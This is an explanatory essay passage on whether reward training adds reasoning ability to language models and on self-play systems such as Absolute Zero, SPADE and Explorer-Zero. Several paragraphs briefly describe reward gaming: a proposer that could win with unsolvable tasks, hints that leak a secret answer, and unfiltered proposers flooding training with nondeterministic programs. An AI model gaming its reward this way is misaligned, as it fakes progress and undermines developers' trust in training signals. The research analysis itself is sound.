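In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared these with versions that another group had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

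The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming and image questions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19, and the base model solved all of those and four more.

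Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. They acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts, but point out that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

They contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from a random start. A language model needs pretraining to earn any reward at all, but pretraining also determines what it tries. Attempts that differ greatly from what it learned in pretraining usually turn into nonsense and fail, so training pushes the model back towards the kinds of attempts it already knew. Sampling 32 attempts per problem instead of eight during training raised coverage slightly. Making the trained model's output more random at test time also helped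 a little, but the base model still had higher coverage at large $k$.

Further evidence comes from how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average $-\log$ probability per token, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. The trained model's answers were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model. However, this test covered only two problems, and perplexity is poor at detecting a single new idea. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

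The paper's tables also contain exceptions to its claim that base models always overtake reward-trained models given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, and at 256 attempts all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The version trained with one of the algorithms was ahead on all three sets of problems. These differences are too small to count as new abilities, but they suggest that a modest amount of reward training can leave coverage roughly unchanged.

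Wu and colleagues counted the problems that each model gained and lost, which an average score can hide. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in the comparisons below:

| Trained model | Both versions solve | Only the trained version | Only the starting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
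| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to luck, since a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts may count as solved or unsolved by chance. But luck alone is unlikely to make the losses exceed the gains in every row. Most problems in the table stayed solvable, so the "narrowing" is a fairly small change in which problems a model can solve. The gains are few, but they are evidence against the strict view that reward training never adds anything.

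### Does longer training help?

Nvidia developed the training method ProRL in response to a suspicion that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that ProRL's developers attributed the earlier results to training on a single kind of task and to making too few updates for a model to start exploring. ProRL therefore trains for longer and, like DeepSeek, periodically resets the reference policy.

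Wu and colleagues' paper, which shares four authors with ProRL, reports mixed results for the method. On a hard set of graph-colouring puzzles, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. On three other tasks, including graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Those three tasks are the best candidates for new abilities, although more attempts might have closed the gap.

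ProRL started with a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The comparison therefore measures what reward training adds to such a model, which may have less left to discover than a base model would.

More training can also reduce coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on similar new ones. Its score with one attempt per problem rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450, but its score with 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9%. Wu and colleagues found a similar decline with a different model and algorithm. Over 300 steps, that model's score with 256 attempts on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, it solved slightly more problems than at the start for part of the run, then lost that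 gain.

So training length alone probably doesn't explain why some runs succeed and others fail. ProRL changed several parts of the procedure at once, so nobody can tell from the finished model which change protected its gains on those three tasks.

### Lucky answers and memorised problems

Pass@k counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would get at least one right on 64% of the problems. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that produces hundreds of confused arguments may still reach the right number in one of them.

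Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K's school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. They left out a seventh problem because they couldn't decide whether the base model's reasoning counted as sound. The base models' rare correct answers therefore often came from sound reasoning, though the AIME sample is tiny.

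Wen and colleagues applied the same test on a much larger scale. Under their metric, CoT-Pass@K, an attempt counts only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on verifiable rewards. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand.

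The base model caught up as usual under ordinary pass@k, but under the stricter score the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, where the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

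They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of attempts are sound, the average reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$, and in a large GRPO group the average advantages are

$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} \;\text{ for sound reasoning,}\qquad \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} \;\text{ for unsound reasoning}$$

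where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, these come to about $+1.0$ and $-0.43$, so sound reasoning becomes more likely. This is a useful result, but it concerns how often a model reasons well on its training problems. It doesn't establish that the base model was unable to reason that way, so Yue and colleagues could accept all of it.

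Wen and colleagues' experiment challenges Yue and colleagues' results more strongly than their theorem does, because it suggests that some of the base model's apparent coverage comes from lucky answers, at least on AIME. But luck can't explain the whole pattern, since Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in programming, where a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by accident. The judge in the experiment may also reject a correct solution for skipping steps, because Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be complete as well as accurate.

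In their own training run, the model came to answer easy training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Once every answer in a group is correct, a reward based only on the final answer no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

Memorisation can also inflate a base model's pass@k. If the model has seen a benchmark problem with its solution, it may recall the solution in one of its many attempts. A trained model that no longer recalls the solution would then appear to have lost an ability. Wen and colleagues can't rule this out for the older benchmarks because they don't know exactly what Qwen2.5 was trained on. AIME 2025 came out after Qwen2.5's training data ended, and the trained model's advantage under the stricter score was especially clear on that benchmark.

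Memorisation may also help to explain why random rewards raised some models' benchmark scores in Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which Wu and colleagues cite. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, and every answer's advantage averages zero over many groups. Any lasting improvement must therefore come from a side effect of the training procedure, perhaps clipping, that strengthens the model's existing tendencies. If the model had memorised many of the test problems, this could be enough to make it recall the answers.

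If contamination explains the gains, random rewards should stop helping on new problems. But useful habits unrelated to memorised answers could produce a similar effect, so a gain from random rewards does not prove contamination. In either case, a higher score on a familiar benchmark does not show that the model learned from the reward. Training a second copy of the model on random rewards would be a good control for most of the experiments in this debate.

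### Combining known skills

Researchers can avoid memorised answers by generating new puzzles, which also lets them control what the model practises. In Countdown, the player must reach a target number using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

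Park and colleagues also removed one pattern, $A/B + C$, from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. Its base model could already write such expressions, but it hardly ever wrote one that solved the puzzle it was given.

It's hard to classify this as either a new ability or an old one made more frequent. The base model already had the pieces, and even the finished shapes, but it didn't reliably use them when they were needed. Park and colleagues decline to choose between the two descriptions, and they consider pass@k too coarse to distinguish them. Their results do support the idea that practice on easier problems can make harder ones solvable, which is a premise of the argument that models can exceed human data.

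This transfer depends on the structure of the solution. In an expression like $A/(B - C/D)$, a model has to write the division before it has worked out the complicated divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used a four-number pattern that divides one number by a combination of the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another. The gap was smaller for the largest model, which was right 80% and 91% of the time.

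Other work tests composition with functions and longer procedures. If $g$ doubles every letter of a word and $f$ reverses it, then $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "ttaacc". According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that reward training can teach a model to nest text functions this way. The paper also describes Composition-RL (2026), in which Xu and colleagues join existing problems into harder ones that a program can still check.

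He and colleagues tested whether practising single operations is enough for a model to learn whole sequences of them. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on whole sequences. Training used inputs or sequences of length 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. Training on single operations often improved those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest for tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. On these tasks, the model trained on single operations did almost every operation correctly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero.

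Their explanation resembles the earlier account of compounding errors in imitation. For a task of $T$ steps, the chance of failure is at most

$$C_T \, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations and $C_T$ measures how well the practice covered the situations that arise during the task. If the model can reach every step without a mistake, $C_T$ is at least $T$. Even with ideal coverage, an error rate of 1% over 30 steps therefore only guarantees a failure rate below 30%. The guarantee gets weaker when the sequence produces situations that were rare in practice, such as a merge that depends on two earlier results.

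The model trained on sequences improved only modestly on tasks that needed skills absent from training, such as building trees from points in several dimensions. Together with the Countdown results, this suggests that reward training can teach a model to combine skills it already has, if it practises combining them. That could still greatly extend what a model can do, but success at combining six numbers is very weak evidence that the same training would enable a model to find a new proof.

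### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, whereas reward-trained models beat their base models with few attempts but fell behind with many. The teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never sample, and training on them raises the probability of those steps directly, even if the student has never produced them itself.

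DeepSeek-R1 itself learned from rewards, though, so it is too simple to conclude that distillation adds abilities and reward training doesn't. Either reward training gave R1 some of the reasoning that it passed on, or R1's much larger base model could already produce all of it. The comparison with the small Qwen model can't show which is true. It was also uneven, since DeepSeek's distilled models had 800,000 examples to copy.

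Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test, starting both methods from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and using the same problems. On Minerva, reward training scored 40.8% with one attempt and imitation scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, imitation reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reward-trained model 55.2%. Imitation kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reward training reduced it on four and increased it on two.

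Reward training sometimes gives a model broader abilities than imitation does. He and colleagues used a program to write worked solutions for their sequence tasks and trained a model to copy them. This model did well on sequences of the lengths it had seen but much worse on longer ones, where the reward-trained model did better. The quality and variety of the examples probably matter at least as much as the choice of method.

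Cai and colleagues' curriculum combines the two approaches by training the model to copy a few of a teacher's solutions before each round of GRPO. Each model copied between 60 and 103 solutions over three rounds. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The paper's totals imply that the base models solved only 38 problems that the trained models did not, whereas Wu and colleagues found more problems lost than gained.

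This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reward alone can give a model new abilities. Cai and colleagues don't report a run that used the teacher's solutions without reward training, so the solutions might account for much of the gain. Even a hundred examples might be enough to teach a model to check its work or try a second method, which the teacher was specifically told to do.

Some of the measurements are also puzzling. For one model, the reported percentages imply that the base version left 53 problems unsolved, but the paper's count is 86. Wen and colleagues trusted another of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge difficult mathematics. Yet in Cai and colleagues' tests, before further training, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 15% of the much easier MATH500. The test conditions may have hindered it, for example by cutting off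 long answers. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to cope with those conditions.

Ordinary reward training sometimes produced large gains in the same experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% it reached with the teacher's help. This is a large exception to the claim that reward training can't extend coverage, unless the low starting score is an artefact, in which case the gain isn't a new ability either.

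### Larger models and longer runs

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs were short. Yue and colleagues' runs ended after 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000. The experiments don't settle whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. In Wu and colleagues' table, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer problems than ProRL's small model, but the models also had different starting points and training, so size may not be the reason.

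DeepSeek-R1-Zero was about twenty times larger, but its improvement on AIME 2024 is consistent with both views. A base model that solves 15.6% of the problems on the first attempt might solve most of the others within a few hundred attempts, or it might never solve some of them. We would need a pass@k curve for the base model to know which.

Epoch AI's tests on open Erdős problems largely avoid lucky answers and memorisation, because the models had to produce a complete formal proof of something with no known solution. But Epoch AI compared GPT-6 Astra only with other finished models. Comparing it with its own base model would be the most direct test of what reward training added. The base model would probably need some imitation training before it could use the tools, and the researchers would have to make sure that this training taught it little else.

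Large values of $k$ would also be expensive. Astra's disproofs of one conjecture cost $47 to $271 each, so 256 attempts at that price would cost roughly $12,000 to $69,000. If a base model could find the same disproof once in 10,000 attempts, the expected cost would be about $470,000 to $2.7 million. The disproof would count as within the base model's reach on a pass@k curve that extended far enough, but hardly anyone would pay that much to find it.

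## Self-play for language models

Reward training needs a steady supply of new problems, because a model stops learning from those it always solves. Building them is expensive. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that large laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. AlphaGo Zero got new positions by playing an opponent that improved along with it, and several groups have looked for a similar source of new problems for language models.

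*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. The term covers methods that have little in common. In some, two copies of a model play a game that one wins and the other loses. In others, one copy, the proposer, sets tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. In still others, a model learns to improve on answers that its own earlier version wrote, with no game and no new tasks.

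### Training against earlier answers

SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), needs a set of prompts with recorded answers. In each round, the previous version of the model, $\pi_t$, writes its own answer $y'$ to every prompt. Training then makes the recorded answer $y^*$ more likely and $y'$ less likely, by lowering the average of

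$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\lambda \Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The new model becomes the opponent in the next round.

Suppose $\pi_t$ already answers exactly as the people in the data do. Then $y^*$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so $\Delta$ averages zero whatever the new model is. Because the loss is convex, any spread in $\Delta$ around zero raises the average loss, so the new model minimizes it by staying equal to $\pi_t$. Training therefore stops changing the model once it matches the distribution of the recorded answers, including their mistakes.

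SPIN gives the model an opponent, but as with other imitation, the model can't surpass the answers it learns from. SPIN can still be useful, because ordinary fine-tuning may stop well short of that limit. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, SPIN's first round roughly matched a standard method that used 62,000 additional pairs of better and worse answers, and its second round did better on most of the test sets. The recorded answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, so the limit was ChatGPT's ability rather than a person's.

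### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed both the recorded answers and the problem set. One language model plays both proposer and solver. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input. Python runs the program on the input and records the output. The system turns this triplet of program, input and output into a task by hiding one part.

For example, `fib` returns 55 for the input 10. In a deduction task, the solver receives `fib` and 10 and has to predict 55. In an abduction task, it receives `fib` and 55 and has to find an input that produces 55. The check runs the program on the solver's answer, so if the output were 1, the inputs 1 and 2 would both be correct. In an induction task, the solver receives some input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python also tests this program on pairs the solver has not seen, which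 would catch the lookup table that passed the three tests for `fib`.

A triplet is valid only if its program runs without error, avoids a list of risky packages and returns the same output when run twice. The proposer's prompt includes a few earlier triplets and an instruction to write something different. The main experiments started from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged.

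If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At success rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the proposer earns 0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. This is true in practice because the system estimates $\bar r$ from a limited number of attempts. The formula itself gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver ever manages, since one success in eight attempts earns 0.875. But a very hard task usually produces no success in so few attempts, and then the proposer earns nothing. With eight attempts and a true success rate of $p$, the expected reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is about 0.07 at a success rate of 1% and reaches its maximum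 of 0.65 at about 26%.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which has extra pretraining on code, achieved the best result among models with 7 billion parameters. Training on code tasks alone raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1% and its average on three programming benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems.

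That comparison partly reflects the starting model. The previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6% after training on 57,000 curated problems. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8%, based on its reported gains. With Llama 3.1, which belongs to a different model family, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points and training on curated problems added 4.5. The method therefore nearly matches training on human problems, but the evidence that it does better is thin. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models gained more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively.

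"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. Chen and colleagues define the zero-data regime as starting from only a base model, and Qwen's base models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The better result with the coder model suggests that this earlier learning matters a great deal.

### Why a proposer is not an opponent

In games like Go, idealised self-play converges on an unbeatable strategy. It's tempting to expect the same of a proposer and a solver.

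Suppose the proposer earned $1 - \bar r$, with no exception for impossible tasks. The two rewards would add up to one on every task, so the game would have the same structure as Go. But the proposer could always win by setting tasks that nobody can solve. For instance, it could write a program that applies a one-way function to a 256-bit number and ask for the input. Self-play could converge to this equilibrium, in which the solver always fails and learns nothing.

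Absolute Zero avoids this outcome by giving the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver never solves. The two roles' rewards then no longer add up to a constant, so the theorem behind the guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply. There is no guarantee that the two roles will converge, or that the solver will be strong if they do.

Even a solver that could handle every task from its proposer might not be very capable. A Go program trains on the same game people want it to win. People want a language model to be good at mathematics or programming in general, but the proposer may keep setting variations on the same string puzzles at the right difficulty. Absolute Zero counters this by instructing the proposer to write something different, but the proposer's reward doesn't depend on variety.

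*SPADE*, by Liu and colleagues, also objects that a model playing both roles can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge. This seems too strong for tasks with code, because anyone can write a program whose output they can't predict, and running it produces an answer that neither role knew. The objection is more convincing for facts, since a model that has never learned a historical date can't set or mark a question about it.

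### Who knows the right answer

R-Zero, another proposer–solver system from 2025, has no program to determine the correct answer. According to Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) in *Explorer-Zero*, its solver attempts each new problem several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. If six attempts in ten give 113, the solver is trained to answer 113. This majority vote works when errors are scattered and fails when the model tends to repeat the same error. In that case, training makes the error more frequent, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin.

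In some fields, software can supply the answer instead. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on planning problems, such as how a factory should divide its time between products. The proposer writes a description of the situation, a mathematical formulation and code to solve it. An established optimisation program solves the formulation to get the correct value. The solver sees only the description and earns most of its reward by reaching that value to within about 1%.

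Jiang and colleagues report that their system matched the best methods using curated data. They also found that rewarding the proposer for the structure of its problems, such as how many constraints share variables, worked better than rewarding it for how often the solver succeeds. But the optimisation program solves only the formulation, so if the description given to the solver leaves out a constraint, the answer key is wrong for the problem as described. A similar error occurs when a valid Lean proof proves the wrong theorem.

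### Games written by a model

SPIRAL (2025) returns to games with a winner, so no one has to supply correct answers. Two copies of a language model play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a trading game, all as text, and the rules determine the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GAMESMITH* that the gains carried over to mathematics and general reasoning, but that SPIRAL's developers saw the supply of games as the limiting factor.

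GameSmith uses language models to write more games. One model writes the rules of a new game, and another writes the code inside a fixed template that controls the rewards and what each player can see. A third model, from a different family, programs the same rules without seeing the first version. The system then plays both versions from identical starting conditions and rejects the game if any result differs. This check is stricter than testing whether the code runs, although both models could misread a rule in the same way. Starting from SPIRAL's three games, the process added 26 new ones and expanded the collection to 336 variants.

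Before self-play, Li and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which had played the games against itself. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised the average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so about seven eighths of the improvement came from imitation. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

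The games account for only part of the gain from imitation. Training on the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised the average to 60.8%, and training on its play in SPIRAL's three games raised it to 60.6%. When Li and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only the moves, the average fell to 28.8%, far below the untrained model's. The smaller model seems to have gained mainly from seeing a stronger model's reasoning, plus a couple of points from the variety of games.

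More games also make self-play harder to run. In many games the first player has an advantage, so a win by the second player is stronger evidence of skill. To account for this, SPIRAL compares each result with a running average for the same game and seat. With hundreds of variants, each game is played too rarely for that average to be reliable. GameSmith instead combines the average of the other plays in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's features, such as board size, and gives the two equal weight when a game has five plays. With SPIRAL's averages, self-play on the new games added only 0.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and made two of the other models slightly worse.

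### Environments and tasks for agents

Liu and colleagues' SPADE gives the proposer a larger job. It writes a complete environment as a Python program, which contains the starting situation, the effect of every action and the rule for the reward. It also writes a hint. The solver then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference:

$$r_{\text{design}} = R_{\text{with hint}} - R_{\text{without hint}}$$

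An environment that the solver completes 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it gets a reward of 0.6. The reward is zero for trivial environments, because the solver doesn't need the hint, and for impossible ones, because the hint doesn't help, so no special rule is needed to discourage impossible tasks.

However, a large difference doesn't show that the solver can learn the task. If the environment picks a secret number and the hint reveals it, the proposer earns the full reward for a task the solver can only guess at without the hint. The one-way function has the same problem when the hint contains the input. The system needs other safeguards against such environments, and SPADE's training recipe includes steps to validate environments and avoid reward hacking.

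At 30 billion parameters, SPADE beat the strongest method with a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. On two tests of multi-step tool use, its scores rose by 5.7 and 13.9 points. Liu and colleagues found that two additions were critical: a memory of earlier environments, and documents from a large pretraining corpus on which the proposer bases new ones. Using these documents brings human writing back into training and partly answers Liu and colleagues' own objection that a model can't set tasks beyond its knowledge.

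Explorer-Zero uses environments that people have built and has a model, the proposer, find tasks inside them. This is difficult because the starting state often doesn't show which tasks are achievable. In a simulated household, the proposer may propose a task that requires an apple in the fridge when there is no apple. Explorer-Zero's proposer therefore explores first, then proposes a task and carries it out. It saves the environment's state when it finishes and after each subtask, such as finding the apple. A solver starts from the same initial state and succeeds if its final state matches the saved one in the relevant respects.

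The saved states also provide intermediate rewards, which are hard to obtain for ordinary reasoning. A solver that fails the whole task still gets credit for the share of subtasks it completed. Suppose that failed attempts at a task with two subtasks complete none, one or both with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all eight attempts in a group fail, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them, so the model has nothing to learn from. With credit for subtasks, all eight receive the same reward only about 0.4% of the time ($0.5^8 + 0.3^8 + 0.2^8$).

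The proposer's difficulty reward is $1 - |2\bar r - 1|$, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also gets small bonuses for declaring subtasks and for using different kinds of action. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that agents completed in a text-based household (ALFWorld), a text-based science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a set of simulated phone apps (AppWorld). Self-Challenging is an earlier method whose proposer writes both tasks and checks but does not learn.

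| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these environments | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Rewards on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

On AppWorld, training on self-generated tasks worked almost as well as training on human ones, which people had spent five months preparing. A version that wrote its tasks without exploring reached only 29.5%. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and subtasks accounted for the rest of the gain. Training on both kinds of task worked best, though the combined runs had 200 extra training steps, which may explain some of their lead.

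People contribute something different to each of these systems:

| System | Starting model | Source of the tasks | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Already fine-tuned on examples | Existing prompts | Recorded answers |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained | The model, within three task types that people designed | Python |
| R-Zero | Pretrained | The model | Agreement among the solver's answers |
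| SPIRAL | Pretrained | Three games that people wrote | The rules of the game |
| GameSmith | Pretrained, then imitates a larger model | Games that models write inside templates | Fixed reward code and model-written rules |
| SPADE | Pretrained | The model, using human documents | Code that the model writes |
| Explorer-Zero | Pretrained and tuned to follow instructions | The model, inside environments that people built | The state that the proposer reached |

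All of them start from a model trained on human text. They differ most in the last column. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and conclude that self-improvement works better the more reliable the check is.

### What prevents collapse

When language models train by self-play, their scores often rise at first, then fall to almost nothing partway through training. Most proposed fixes change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tasks that enter training matters more than the reward.

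Qwen3-4B-Base was trained as both proposer and solver on a version of Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. An optional filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, every proposal that the system could read entered the training data.

The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other 15 attempts. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program returns a single whole number. The model's initial accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

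| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
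| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, even when both rewards used the real output. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run. For example, Python may print the members of a set in a different order each time, so a solver that understands the program can still be marked wrong. The training data filled with such programs, and good reasoning no longer earned more reward than bad. This is a better explanation for why the solver stopped improving than for why it lost ability it already had. The proposer and solver share weights, so training the proposer may have caused some of that loss.

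The small language can't produce ambiguous programs. There, solvers rewarded based on the real output stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. Attempts agree most easily when they all give the same answer regardless of the question. In Python, the unfiltered runs reached this state within about 200 steps, with almost perfect agreement and almost no correct answers. The small-language figures come from only 150 test problems per run, so a difference like that between 0.58 and 0.60 means little.

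Surprisingly, when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off, giving the proposer access to the real outputs made the Python runs collapse faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on the same wrong answer. In the small language, though, the run with this proposer ended at 0.38 and the run without it at 0.18, so giving the proposer better information isn't always harmful.

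The filter worked even when agreement was the only reward, which is more surprising. Those solvers were never told whether an answer was correct, yet their accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67. If the base model's wrong answers mostly differed from one another, its most common answer would usually have been right, and rewarding agreement would have made the solvers give that answer more often. Some of the rise may also come from learning the required answer format.

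Pu and colleagues also admitted some of the rejected programs in runs with agreement as the reward. Accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% admitted but fell to 0.004 with 40%. With only 5% admitted, the gap in the training data between how often the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy hardly changed at that level, so a developer who watched only the test score would have had little warning.

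They conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tested, but they didn't test an important one, Absolute Zero's, which gives the proposer nothing for a task that the solver never solves. Their own proposer earned the maximum when the solver always failed, which gave it a strong incentive to write programs with unpredictable output. Absolute Zero's rule might have slowed the collapse, but the study can't show whether it would have prevented it.

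The runs may also vary a good deal by chance. At step 500, accuracy was 0.686 with a strict filter, but 0.481 when the researchers relaxed the filter after 150 steps to admit 5% of rejected programs. Admitting 5% from the start left accuracy at 0.668. It would be odd if admitting them later did more harm, so repeated runs would be needed to separate the effect of the schedule from chance.

The filter doesn't keep new tasks coming, either. In the strict run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from tasks it had already stored, until it stopped improving at about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training data, mostly because the rest were too easy or too hard. A proposer is meant to keep training from running out of useful problems, but this one ran out too. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside from time to time.

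### Starting from random weights

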